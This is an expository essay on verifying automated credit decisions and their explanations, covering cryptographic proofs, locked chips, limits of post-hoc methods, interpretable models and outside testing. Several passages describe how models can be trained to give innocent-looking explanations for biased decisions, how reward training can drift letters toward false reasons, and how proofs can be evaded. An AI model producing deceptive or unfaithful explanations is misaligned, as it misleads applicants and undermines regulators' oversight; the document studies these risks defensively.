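The scheme fills a gap left by the case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An official who receives a description of a scoring model can't tell whether that model scored the complainant. If the company had published a commitment first, she could check the model against it. Applicants can also compare their letters, and if all the letters refer to the same A, the lender applied one rule to everybody. The lender can also prove other facts, such as that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender had been different.

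As described, the scheme covers only decisions. To cover reasons too, the lender would have to include the explanation method in A and "card use" in C. The lender would also need another way to prove that the inputs are accurate, since a correct calculation on the wrong income gives the wrong score. The applicant can help check them, because she knows most of her own data and can ask to see what is in B.

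Kroll and colleagues accept that following a rule consistently does not make it a good rule, though they also describe techniques for avoiding discrimination. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code. That is a fair criticism of the attempt to prevent discrimination, but it matters less for an explanation requirement, because an applicant needs a truthful account of a bad rule to contest it.

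### Proving a LIME explanation

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, worked out how to prove that the explanation itself was computed correctly. They point out that a bank has an incentive to give a refused applicant an explanation she cannot contest, because she might use the true one to prove discrimination in court. If the model is secret, the bank can run LIME on a different model from the one that made the decision, or adjust LIME's settings until a harmless reason ranks first.

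With ExpProof, the bank first commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's general design is public, and LIME's settings are either public or covered by a commitment. The applicant's side supplies another random number with her application. The bank's program adds the two numbers and uses the sum to generate the variants of her application that LIME needs, so neither side can choose variants that suit it. The bank then sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof.

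The proof covers each stage of LIME. It shows that the variants came from the combined random number, that the committed model produced the decision and the outputs for all the variants, and that the listed factors are the largest in the fitted rule. Proof software handles only whole numbers and fairly simple arithmetic, so two stages needed special treatment. One is the formula that gives near variants more weight, which ExpProof replaces with a table of values calculated in advance.

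The other is fitting the simple rule. Proving every step of the search for the best fit would take a great deal of computation, so ExpProof checks the answer instead. The bank supplies the rule and a second set of numbers, from which anyone can calculate a lower limit on any rule's error. This error includes LIME's penalty for using many factors. If the bank's rule has an error of 4.02 and the limit is 4.00, no other rule can be better by more than 0.02, regardless of how the bank found its rule.

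Yadav and colleagues also tried a variation of LIME called BorderLIME. If an applicant is far below the pass mark, the model may also refuse every nearby variant of the application, so a method that uses only acceptances and refusals has no differing decisions to compare. BorderLIME moves away from the real application in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed.

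They tested these methods on three standard datasets called Adult, Credit and German Credit, which have 14, 23 and 20 inputs. The models were neural networks with two layers of 16 units each and random forests, which are collections of decision trees, with five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 variants and listed five factors. The average costs, on a server with 64 processors, were:

| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
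|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, standard LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, standard LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

These figures are for a version of LIME that gives all the variants equal weight, which Yadav and colleagues thought was probably the most practical. With the distance weights, standard LIME on a neural network took up to about a minute and a half. Converting the networks to the whole-number arithmetic that the proof software uses lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

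At 1.17 minutes each, three such servers could prove explanations for all 1,048,576 of the lender's decisions in a year. But the test models were tiny, and a lender whose model combines thousands of trees would need much more computing time, because the proof has to cover 300 runs of the model for every applicant.

ExpProof handles most of the ways explanation code can fail well. A stale explanation would fail verification, because the proof requires the decision and the explanation to come from the same committed model. If the lender deletes the explanation code or switches it off for small loans, some applicants get letters without proofs. The lender can substitute a different explanation only after the proof, in the program that turns a factor into a sentence, and anyone who compares the letter with the proof will notice the change.

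A credit notice must give reasons, but LIME produces only a list of factors. The lender would also have to prove that it ran the comparison with other applicants that turns those factors into reasons. This proof should take little extra computing.

ExpProof has a more serious limitation, which Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. It does not help if the bank has trained the model itself to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. A developer can do this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the desired explanations. The proof still passes because the bank has committed to that model and run LIME on it correctly.

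Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would take a zero-knowledge proof of training, which shows how the model got its weights. Researchers are trying to produce such proofs for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with one to two billion parameters, in which proving the operations it covers in one pass over 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds. Training a model takes a vast number of passes. Even a complete proof would show only that the lender followed a certain training procedure, and somebody would still have to read the procedure and notice the extra term.

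### What it costs to prove a large model's output

If a language model writes the decision and the reasons together, one proof can cover both. Until recently, producing such a proof was very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 100-token paragraph of reasons would have taken about three days. The paper concluded that such proofs were impractical.

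Proving has become much faster since then. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), also from November, describes a system that proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds.

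| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Average proving time | about 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | about 19 MB | about 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core | about 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Extra computing | 72 to 94 times ordinary use | 41 to 50 times ordinary use |
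| Hides the model's weights | yes | no |

The two rows on computing are only roughly comparable, because each developer measured overhead against different software. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, the lender could prove all its decisions for about $67,000 a year, although storing the proofs would take nearly 150 terabytes.

The lender does not have to produce a proof for every letter. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the lender commits to the model, the inputs and the letter at the time, it can produce the proof later. An inspector could wait until the letters have gone out and ask for proofs for 60 randomly chosen refusals, which would cost the lender less than $4. As before, a sample of that size would probably expose a lender that had produced 5% of its letters some other way, but the inspector would no longer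 have to judge whether any of the reasons sounds false.

But the lender would have to change how it runs its model. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on different machines, and one different token can change everything after it. Both systems therefore apply their proofs to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers scored 192 replies from the ordinary model, none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest lender that served the ordinary model would therefore fail the inspection. Serving the whole-number version may reduce accuracy somewhat. For two of the three models Solberg tested, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within about 1.7 percentage points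 of the original model's.

The systems also differ in how much of a letter they cover. By default, FlashProve checks a single token, though it can check every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Solberg points out that a reply that has been cut short still passes. A lender could therefore cut each letter off just before the reasons. Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would give away a secret model, so Sable suits open models, or audits by someone the developer trusts with the weights. With either system, the checker should also demand to see the lender's instruction to the model, because letters would still pass if the model had been told to choose from a list of approved reasons.

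These are research systems. Ticong notes that Anthropic does not maintain FlashProve's code and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. The FlashProve team formally proved the method secure, but Help Net Security reports that the team would not promise that the paper, the formal version and the running program match.

Faster checks are possible with weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the operator commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals a small selection of them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof using an older system. The protocol replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with one about how much different models' internal values differ. That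 may be good enough for routine checks, but an operator with a lot to hide could look for cases where the assumption fails.

### Chips that refuse unapproved software

Proofs and attestation expose a breach after it happens. A more drastic proposal is to have AI chips prevent it by refusing to run a model unless both the model and its explanation code carry a regulator's signature. Current AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 already support attestation, which provides some of the groundwork. In January 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed adding rules to this mechanism, such as an operating licence that lapses unless the authorities renew it.

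A chip that enforces an explanation requirement is still only an idea, and the political debate has been about smuggling instead. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed that export-controlled chips be able to report their location. Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches into chips that August, and in December it was reported to have developed location software that customers could choose to install.

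Chip-level rules would also miss many of the decisions that explanation laws cover. A scorecard, or a model made of a few thousand decision trees, runs on any office computer, so a landlord can sort 40 applicants on his laptop without an AI chip. Chip-level rules would make more sense for very large models, which only a limited number of data centres can run.

Whoever holds the signing key would decide what everyone else may run. If the lender holds it, the chip gives no protection against the lender. If a regulator holds it, urgent repairs have to wait for an official, and a thief who steals the key can approve anything. Requiring separate signatures from the developer and an auditor would reduce the risk, as would a public Merkle log of everything they sign. Proofs can also depend on a secret. ExpProof uses a kind of commitment whose setup involves a secret number, and anyone who kept that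 number could forge proofs. The usual precaution is to have many people generate it jointly, so that it stays secret as long as at least one of them destroys their share. Sable relies on hash functions and has no such secret.

Locked chips would also take control away from their owners, an objection that applies even when the rule is a good one. An owner who cannot change the software cannot repair it, study it or remove something harmful from it. Leilani Gilpin's talk *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving* gives a mild example from cars. Her group at MIT wanted cars to explain their own faults. Drivers can record their car's internal messages through a socket, but manufacturers do not publish what the codes mean, so researchers have to decipher them for each make and model. A locked system could shut such researchers out altogether.

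Eben Moglen, a lawyer long active in the free software movement, introduced Gilpin's talk by saying that the right to read a program's source code was a good idea that is becoming less relevant. He thought the modern equivalent was being able to ask an autonomous system what it is doing. On that view, an explanation requirement gives people back some of the control they have lost to complicated software, and a supporter might accept some locking to get it.

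Attestation is a less restrictive compromise. Owners can install whatever they like, but they cannot pass it off as the approved version. A hobbyist would lose nothing, while a lender that changed its software could not show the regulator a valid attestation.

### What no checker can decide

A sceptic may object, citing Rice's theorem of 1953, that all this checking is impossible in principle. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, for example whether it always gives the true reason for a decision.

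This follows from Alan Turing's earlier proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose we build a notice program around any program P. When application number n arrives, the notice program runs P for n steps. It prints the true reason if P has not stopped by then, and a false one otherwise. The notice program is therefore truthful for every possible application only if P never stops. An algorithm that could check whether any notice program is always truthful could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

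So a regulator cannot have a program that takes in any lender's software and always determines correctly whether its explanations are honest. Rice's theorem does not prevent her from checking what the software did in one case, because that calculation has already finished, and a zero-knowledge proof of a single refusal covers only that case. The theorem also does not apply to a program with a limited number of possible inputs. If the lender uses only card use, time in the job and income, in the ranges given earlier for the log, there are fewer than 10 million possible applications, and a computer can try them all. With 20 inputs of 100 values each, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible applications, which is far too many to try, but the obstacle would then be computing time rather than Rice's theorem.

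The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Kroll and colleagues note that testing works much better on programs designed to be tested, and that a developer can supply a program with a mathematical proof of some property, which the user's computer verifies before running the program. A regulator could therefore make the lender supply a proof she can check, and refuse to approve explanation code without one, rather than analyse whatever software the lender wrote.

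## The argument that attached explanations prove little even when they are left in place

Suppose the lender does everything the engineers ask. It commits to its model, proves that this model refused the applicant, and proves that an unaltered copy of LIME ranked card use first. Yadav and colleagues admit that those proofs do not help if the lender trained the model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Some critics go further and argue that ordinary explanation methods leave operators so much choice that they can mislead people without training the model this way or changing the code.

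### One refusal, many explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, start from the interests of those who give explanations and those who receive them. A company that builds software to help doctors recognise skin cancer wants its explanations to be useful, because it shares the doctors' goal. A bank that refuses a loan has the incentive Yadav and colleagues described, to give an explanation that nobody can contest.

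People do sometimes trust explanations from those with opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues suggest that this trust depends on repeated dealings, in which someone who gives a bad explanation loses credibility and is worse off in later dealings. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and goes elsewhere, so the two sides rarely deal with each other again.

The bank can choose its explanation because there is no unique way to divide a complicated model's decision among its inputs. Suppose the model refuses anyone who both uses more than 80% of their card limit and has held their job for less than 18 months. The applicant is at 85% and 14 months. Either lower card balances or four more months in the job would have got her the loan, so the bank could truthfully give either explanation. US credit law would require it to give both, because lenders must state every principal reason, but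 with 20 inputs there may be far more possible reasons than would fit in a letter.

Explanation methods deal with this ambiguity differently. LIME measures how the score changes when the applicant's inputs change slightly. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group and divides the difference in score among her inputs. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision.

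Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain the same model's prediction for the same person. The model predicted from 12 census items whether someone earned more than $50,000. One version of SHAP gave a lot of weight to the person's age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked capital gains first. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

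The reasons also depend on which model the operator builds. On a diabetes dataset, two models of similar accuracy agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained a shared prediction differently for each. On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations for a model that was 96% accurate were hard to distinguish from those for a model trained on random labels. These comparisons show individual cases from small public datasets, so they do not establish how often methods disagree in commercial lending. Other researchers have shown that operators can also manipulate post-hoc methods, but Bordt and colleagues' argument does not depend on this.

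To contest the lender's choice, the applicant would need a correct explanation, and for a complicated model there isn't one. Even an examiner with the source code and training data would have difficulty contesting it, though she could rule out tampering and confirm that the lender ran a standard method with sensible settings. If the lender's neural network predicts well, the examiner could hardly insist on a different network just because it would have produced different reasons.

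Some explanations are still plainly false. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a letter that cites employment stability when the model does not use it. Anyone with a list of the model's inputs can refute that. The paper's example of cherry-picking is more troubling because everything in the letter is true. A bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man.

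This is a problem for the Court of Justice's suggestion, in the Dun & Bradstreet case, that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A regulator can test whether such a statement is true, but a company with 100 true statements to choose from can pick the least embarrassing one. A rule could narrow that choice by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group in advance, although the company would still choose the model.

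### What an applicant learns from one explanation

A true explanation may also give her very little information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The test starts with every model the lender might plausibly be using. When the applicant learns that the lender refused her, she can cross out the models that would have accepted her. When she gets the explanation, she can cross out those that would have produced a different one. The explanation is informative only if the models left after the second step form a less complex set than those left after the first. They measure a set's complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the models in the set can fit random labels.

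By this test, counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. So are explanations based on the slope of the score, a group in which the paper includes LIME. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant in its letter that her score would rise by 5 points for every 10 percentage points she cuts from her card use. If the slope of the model's score can change abruptly, the slope at 85% card use implies nothing about the score at 80%, let alone at 69%. The explanation becomes informative if the lender guarantees that the slope changes only slowly, or that the explanation holds for all applications within a stated distance of hers.

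The theorem allows for very strange models, and most real credit models are probably better behaved. But the applicant cannot know this unless the lender tells her, and a regulator can hold the lender to a guarantee. Without additions of this kind, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc methods would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. They later gave the paper a milder title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

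### Checking explanations from letters alone

A consumer group might try to expose false explanations by collecting thousands of letters and comparing them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many letters the group would need.

The auditor receives a random sample of applications, with the model's decision and explanation for each. She cannot see the model or submit applications of her own. Each explanation has a region around the application and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside it. For example, an explanation might be that the model refuses everyone with card use of 80% to 90%, 10 to 18 months in their job and an income of $3,000 to $3,400.

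An explanation's local loss is the share of applicants in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree. Suppose the auditor tolerates a loss of up to 10%, and her sample contains 50 people in that region, of whom the model accepted 12. The rule is wrong for 24% of them, so the explanation fails. The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss, which is the share of all applicants whose explanations fail. A low explainability loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because explanations that match the model can still mislead.

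The auditor can test an explanation only if her sample includes other people in its region. Let λ be the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region, and ε the larger of the two errors she is willing to accept in her estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, whatever method she uses, there are models and explanations for which her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time unless her sample is larger than

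c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the required number of letters grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also gave an auditing method whose sample size depends on λ in nearly the same way, so audits are feasible when the regions are large.

Regions tend to shrink quickly as a model takes in more data about each person. Suppose half of all applicants resemble the refused woman on any one input, and the inputs are independent. With three inputs, one applicant in eight resembles her on all of them. With 20 inputs, one in 1,048,576 does, and the lender handles that many applications in a year. If her explanation covers only people who resemble her on every input, a year's letters will include about one other person to test it on.

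| Share of applicants in the region | Expected number in a year's 1,048,576 applications |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 131,072 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 105 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 1 in 1.16 billion | about 0.001 |

The last row comes from an artificial example in the paper. The data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model treats the middle one differently. Near the outer sphere, any explanation based on a straight-line rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is one in 1.16 billion, and the lender would need about 1,100 years of applications to expect one person in the region.

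Real applicants are not spread over spheres, and their inputs are related, so real regions may contain more people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations can be audited when the data are a table with few columns. Their framework does not cover SHAP, because SHAP does not define a region. It also assumes that the auditor cannot choose what to submit, whereas an inspector with access to the model can invent as many near neighbours of the refused applicant as she likes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a third-party auditor with more access is the only solution. Groups such as noyb can use complaints to find missing explanations, but they cannot find false ones reliably from letters alone.

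Without access to the model, an inspector could read a letter that gives a false reason and not know it. If she could recognise false reasons, finding them would be easy. If 1% of the lender's letters gave false reasons, a random sample of 300 would contain three of them on average, and the probability of it containing at least one would be about 95%, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.95.

### Where post-hoc explanations still help

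Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's actual reasoning. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments. In one study they cite, radiologists working with AI and images highlighting what had influenced the model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the AI alone. The highlights made them more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, post-hoc explanations helped people predict how changing a model's inputs would change its output.

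Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues that a simplified explanation goes wrong only if it omits something that mattered in the particular case. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch pedal, although this leaves out almost everything about how an engine works. Similarly, scientists use the ideal gas law even though it ignores the size of molecules.

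These replies work well against the claim that post-hoc explanations are worthless, but less well against Bordt and colleagues, who accept that such explanations can help when the people giving and receiving them want the same thing. Radiologists and the makers of their software mostly want the same thing, as do scientists modelling a gas. But a bank writing a refusal letter may have a reason to omit the detail that mattered to its decision.

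The UK's data protection regulator accepts these methods in its guidance, ICO's *Task 3 build*, if operators are confident that the tool suits its purpose and tell the people affected that it does not give a full picture of the model. This warning makes the explanation less misleading, but it does not help an applicant work out what is missing.

Other writers want the law to be stricter. *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, urges policymakers to distinguish between models that people can understand from the start and explanations computed afterwards, especially where the stakes are high. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that people cannot properly contest a decision using post-hoc explanations, because these have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind it. It adds that explanations that vary arbitrarily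 between similar cases are worse than none, since they give a false impression of transparency. The claim that there is no formal relationship is a little too strong, because LIME's rule has a precise relationship to the model's scores near the application, which Yadav and colleagues relied on in their proofs. But the rule does not describe how the model computed those scores.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

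In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposed avoiding the problem by using interpretable models. She has argued that if a separate explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original.

An interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box, though many people assume otherwise. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, with Google and several universities, ran a competition to predict loan defaults from credit histories. Rudin writes in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright* that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not believe an accurate interpretable model was possible. Researchers later produced models for the same data that matched the accuracy of deep learning and were small enough to fit on an index card. *Amazing Things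 Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows one of them, a single small decision tree.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this should be common with data of this kind. Two borrowers with identical applications may behave differently because one loses her job a year later, which no model can predict from the application. A very complex model will fit such accidents in its training data and then do worse on new borrowers, so analysts turn to simpler kinds of model. Many of these usually perform about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large enough, it probably includes some that a person can follow. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, supported part of this argument mathematically by showing that noisier data lead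 to a larger share of good models.

Rudin encountered the problem in practice while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple standard method. The power company's engineers could understand the simple model, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data.

Much of this evidence comes from Rudin and her collaborators, but other researchers have found similar results with tables of data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compared versions of the same system on 55 datasets. An inspectable version was 82.87% accurate, compared with 83.05% for a single black-box model and 83.33% for several combined. The differences were not statistically significant. If the larger gap held for the lender's 1,048,576 applications a year,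 the inspectable version would make about 4,800 more wrong predictions. It is also only modestly inspectable, because although it shows how much weight each past case had in a prediction, it compares cases using 512 numbers that have no obvious meaning to an applicant.

Some studies do find that interpretable models are less accurate or slower to train. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, though the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable one was limited. It also describes a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off with accuracy, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that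 those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. A lender trains a model once and uses it many thousands of times, so the longer training time is probably acceptable.

*Transparent AI* (2025) notes that the gap may be wider for data with very many inputs or subtle patterns. Rudin herself says that complex neural networks dominate language and image recognition, where the right answer is usually certain and extra complexity helps. She points to some interpretable networks for images, including one that identifies a bird by comparing its parts with those of typical birds. No comparable substitute exists for a large language model that reads a whole loan file. A lender could use such a model only to extract figures from the documents, then enter those figures into a scorecard. The applicant could check the figures, and the scorecard would supply the reasons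 for the decision.

Rudin proposed that regulators forbid black-box models in decisions that deeply affect someone's life, including home loans and bail, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. The exception could be hard to police, because a lender knows its data best and has little incentive to look for an interpretable model. A regulator could give the data to outside researchers, as FICO did.

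An interpretable model still leaves the operator some choice. The lender chooses the comparison group, and it could also pick a scorecard with convenient reasons from the many that are equally accurate (the Rashomon effect). Those reasons would at least be true of the scorecard used for the decision. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to resist manipulation better, but knew of no research that had tested them between parties with opposing interests.

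### Testing the model from outside

Where a black box is unavoidable, Bordt and colleagues would have examiners ignore the operator's explanations. An examiner can check whether an explanation fits the model only if she can submit applications to the model, and in that case she might as well test it directly.

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had reached a similar position in 2017. They feared that the search for a right to an explanation would create a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that does them little good. They saw more promise in studying a model from outside by querying it, because a company can allow this without revealing its trade secrets.

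For the refused loan, an examiner could try ten other values for each of the 20 inputs and see which ones reverse the decision. A credit model can process those 200 submissions almost instantly. But if the applicant has two problems, each enough for a refusal, no single change will reverse the decision. Testing every pair of inputs takes 19,000 submissions, and testing every group of three takes 1.14 million. The examiner can also look for the reason that the bank in the cherry-picking example withheld, by resubmitting 1,000 applications with only the applicant's gender changed. If the model does not take gender as an input but infers it from other data, the examiner has to work out which data to change.

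Testing from outside doesn't produce a single correct reason either, but it moves the choice of method from the lender to the examiner, who has no interest in hiding discrimination. Attestation or a published commitment could help show that the examiner is testing the model that decides real cases. Bordt and colleagues add that researchers still do not know exactly which legal questions such tests can settle.

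Peter McCluskey, in the 2023 blog post *Require AGI to be Explainable*, suggested how to extend the approach to general AI systems. Separate, more specialised AI systems, which people had vetted carefully, would experiment to find what changes a system's answer, rather than asking the system why it gave that answer. His example is a system deciding whether a photograph shows a bush or a tree. Changing one pixel at a time would produce a list too long to read. When he asked GPT-4 which features to vary, it proposed the plant's height, trunk and branches, which are much closer to what a person would want to know.

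If a regulator runs the vetted system on its own machines, the lender cannot edit it, but the regulator must then trust whoever built and vetted it. McCluskey also noted that some answers depend on more than the immediate question. A system with a memory may classify the plant differently after a conversation about Christmas trees. If someone asks a system whether it plans to take over the world, testing small changes to the wording will explain little, because the answer probably depends on what the system believes about its chances. Testers would have to find and alter that belief inside the model, and McCluskey did not know whether this was feasible. A loan decision is much more like classifying the plant than answering the question about taking over the world.

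Governments already do some outside testing. The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition algorithms that anyone may submit, and Rudin proposes extending the programme to other high-stakes systems. She also describes a case in which a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its software for analysing mixed DNA samples. Outsiders raised concerns about the software's accuracy, and the office eventually stopped using it. The judge later noted estimates that, with four or more people's DNA in a sample, the risk of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50%, which no explanation of an individual result would have revealed.

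### Requiring a justification

Some legal scholars think the law should require reasons why a decision was right instead of an explanation of how the software reached it. Bordt and colleagues quote Mireille Hildebrandt's view that data protection law requires "the justification of such decision-making" rather than an account of its heuristics. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban similarly want people to be able to challenge the normative grounds of a decision.

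Under such a duty, the lender would have to defend its refusal on the merits. It might show that 14% of past borrowers with high card use and a new job defaulted, compared with 5% of other borrowers (the figures are invented). The applicant could reply that the data are old, or that she changed jobs for a higher salary. The lender would need statistics and records for this but not the explanation code, so it would gain nothing by deleting the code.

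This duty is stricter than American credit law, which does not require lenders to explain why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that refused someone because of the age of her car would have to show that owners of old cars default more often, and perhaps also that it is fair to hold this against her. Courts and regulators would then judge lending policy, which they usually leave to lenders, and each dispute would probably take longer.

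A good justification for a decision need not be the real reason for it. Suppose a model refused a loan applicant because of her postcode. The lender could still defend the refusal by citing her card use, and its statistics might all be accurate. American law forbids this by requiring lenders to give the actual reasons. An examiner could expose it by resubmitting the application with only the postcode changed and checking whether the model then approves the loan. A regulator who asks for justifications therefore still needs access to the model.

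## Whether AI systems will alter their own explanations

An examiner who tests a lender's model from outside learns how it behaves that day. By the next month, it might behave differently or produce different explanations without anyone at the lender deciding to change it. How likely this is depends mostly on what the system has write access to.

A fixed model cannot change any code or data, including the code that explains its decisions. The scorecard that gave the refused applicant 52 points takes three inputs and returns a number, and it will return the same number for the same inputs next year. Any change to the explanation code around it would have to come from staff, vendors or other software.

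When a language model explains its own decisions, the same trained weights produce both the decision and the explanation. Retraining the model may therefore change its explanations as well as its decisions, even if nobody edits the code.

If an agent with write access maintains the lender's systems, the files it can edit may include the explanation method, the notice program or the log.

### How training can change the reasons

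A lender might use a language model to write its refusal letters and retrain the model every month to reduce complaints. For the same kind of refusal, the model sometimes gives the applicant's card use as the reason and sometimes their time in the job. In this invented example, 30% of the letters that cite card use lead to a complaint, compared with 10% of those that cite time in the job. If training rewards every letter that causes no complaint, letters that cite time in the job are rewarded more often. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely, so after a few months most letters may cite time in the job, including those to people refused because of their card use.

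The lender's version history would show only routine retraining. An attestation would correctly confirm that the approved model wrote the letters.

In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) found a similar weakness in two medical systems. Both examined scans of lung nodules, judged whether each nodule was cancerous, and scored visual features such as its texture. The developers presented the feature scores as the explanation for the diagnosis, but each network produced the two in separate branches, and nobody had shown that the features were related to the diagnosis.

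Elton proposed measuring the connection at the layer where the branches divide, which holds a list of numbers, L₁ to L_N. The mutual information (MI) between two quantities measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, and is zero if they are unrelated. For a diagnosis D and a feature A, the score is the sum of MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, A) over the whole list. In a network with two numbers at this layer, the diagnosis might depend only on L₁ and the feature only on L₂. Each product would then contain a zero, so the score would be zero. If both depended only on L₁, each with a mutual information of 0.8, the score would be 0.64.

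A low score is good evidence against an explanation, but a high score is weaker evidence for it, because the diagnosis and the feature could both depend on L₁ without the feature affecting the diagnosis. Elton's other check is to train a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the listed features alone. If this model is less accurate than the original network, the network must be using something the explanation leaves out. A regulator could check a lender the same way, by predicting its decisions from the reasons in its letters.

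### Testing written reasons with a hint

Researchers usually test a language model's reasons by adding a hint to the question. With loan files, the test would go like this:

1. Give the model 200 files and record its decisions.
2. Give it the same files with an added note, for example that the branch manager has a bad feeling about this applicant.
3. Pick out the files where the decision changed from approval to refusal.
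4. Count how many of the written reasons for those refusals mention the note.

If 50 decisions changed and 10 of their explanations mention the note, the model disclosed the influence 20% of the time. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some decisions may have changed by chance. A careful tester therefore runs the original files several times too.

The tester knows what a true explanation should mention because she planted the cause. Planting the cause also limits the test, because a model that discloses a planted note might still not disclose that an applicant's postcode affected its decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness about planted hints from faithfulness in ordinary use, and cites research that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use too.

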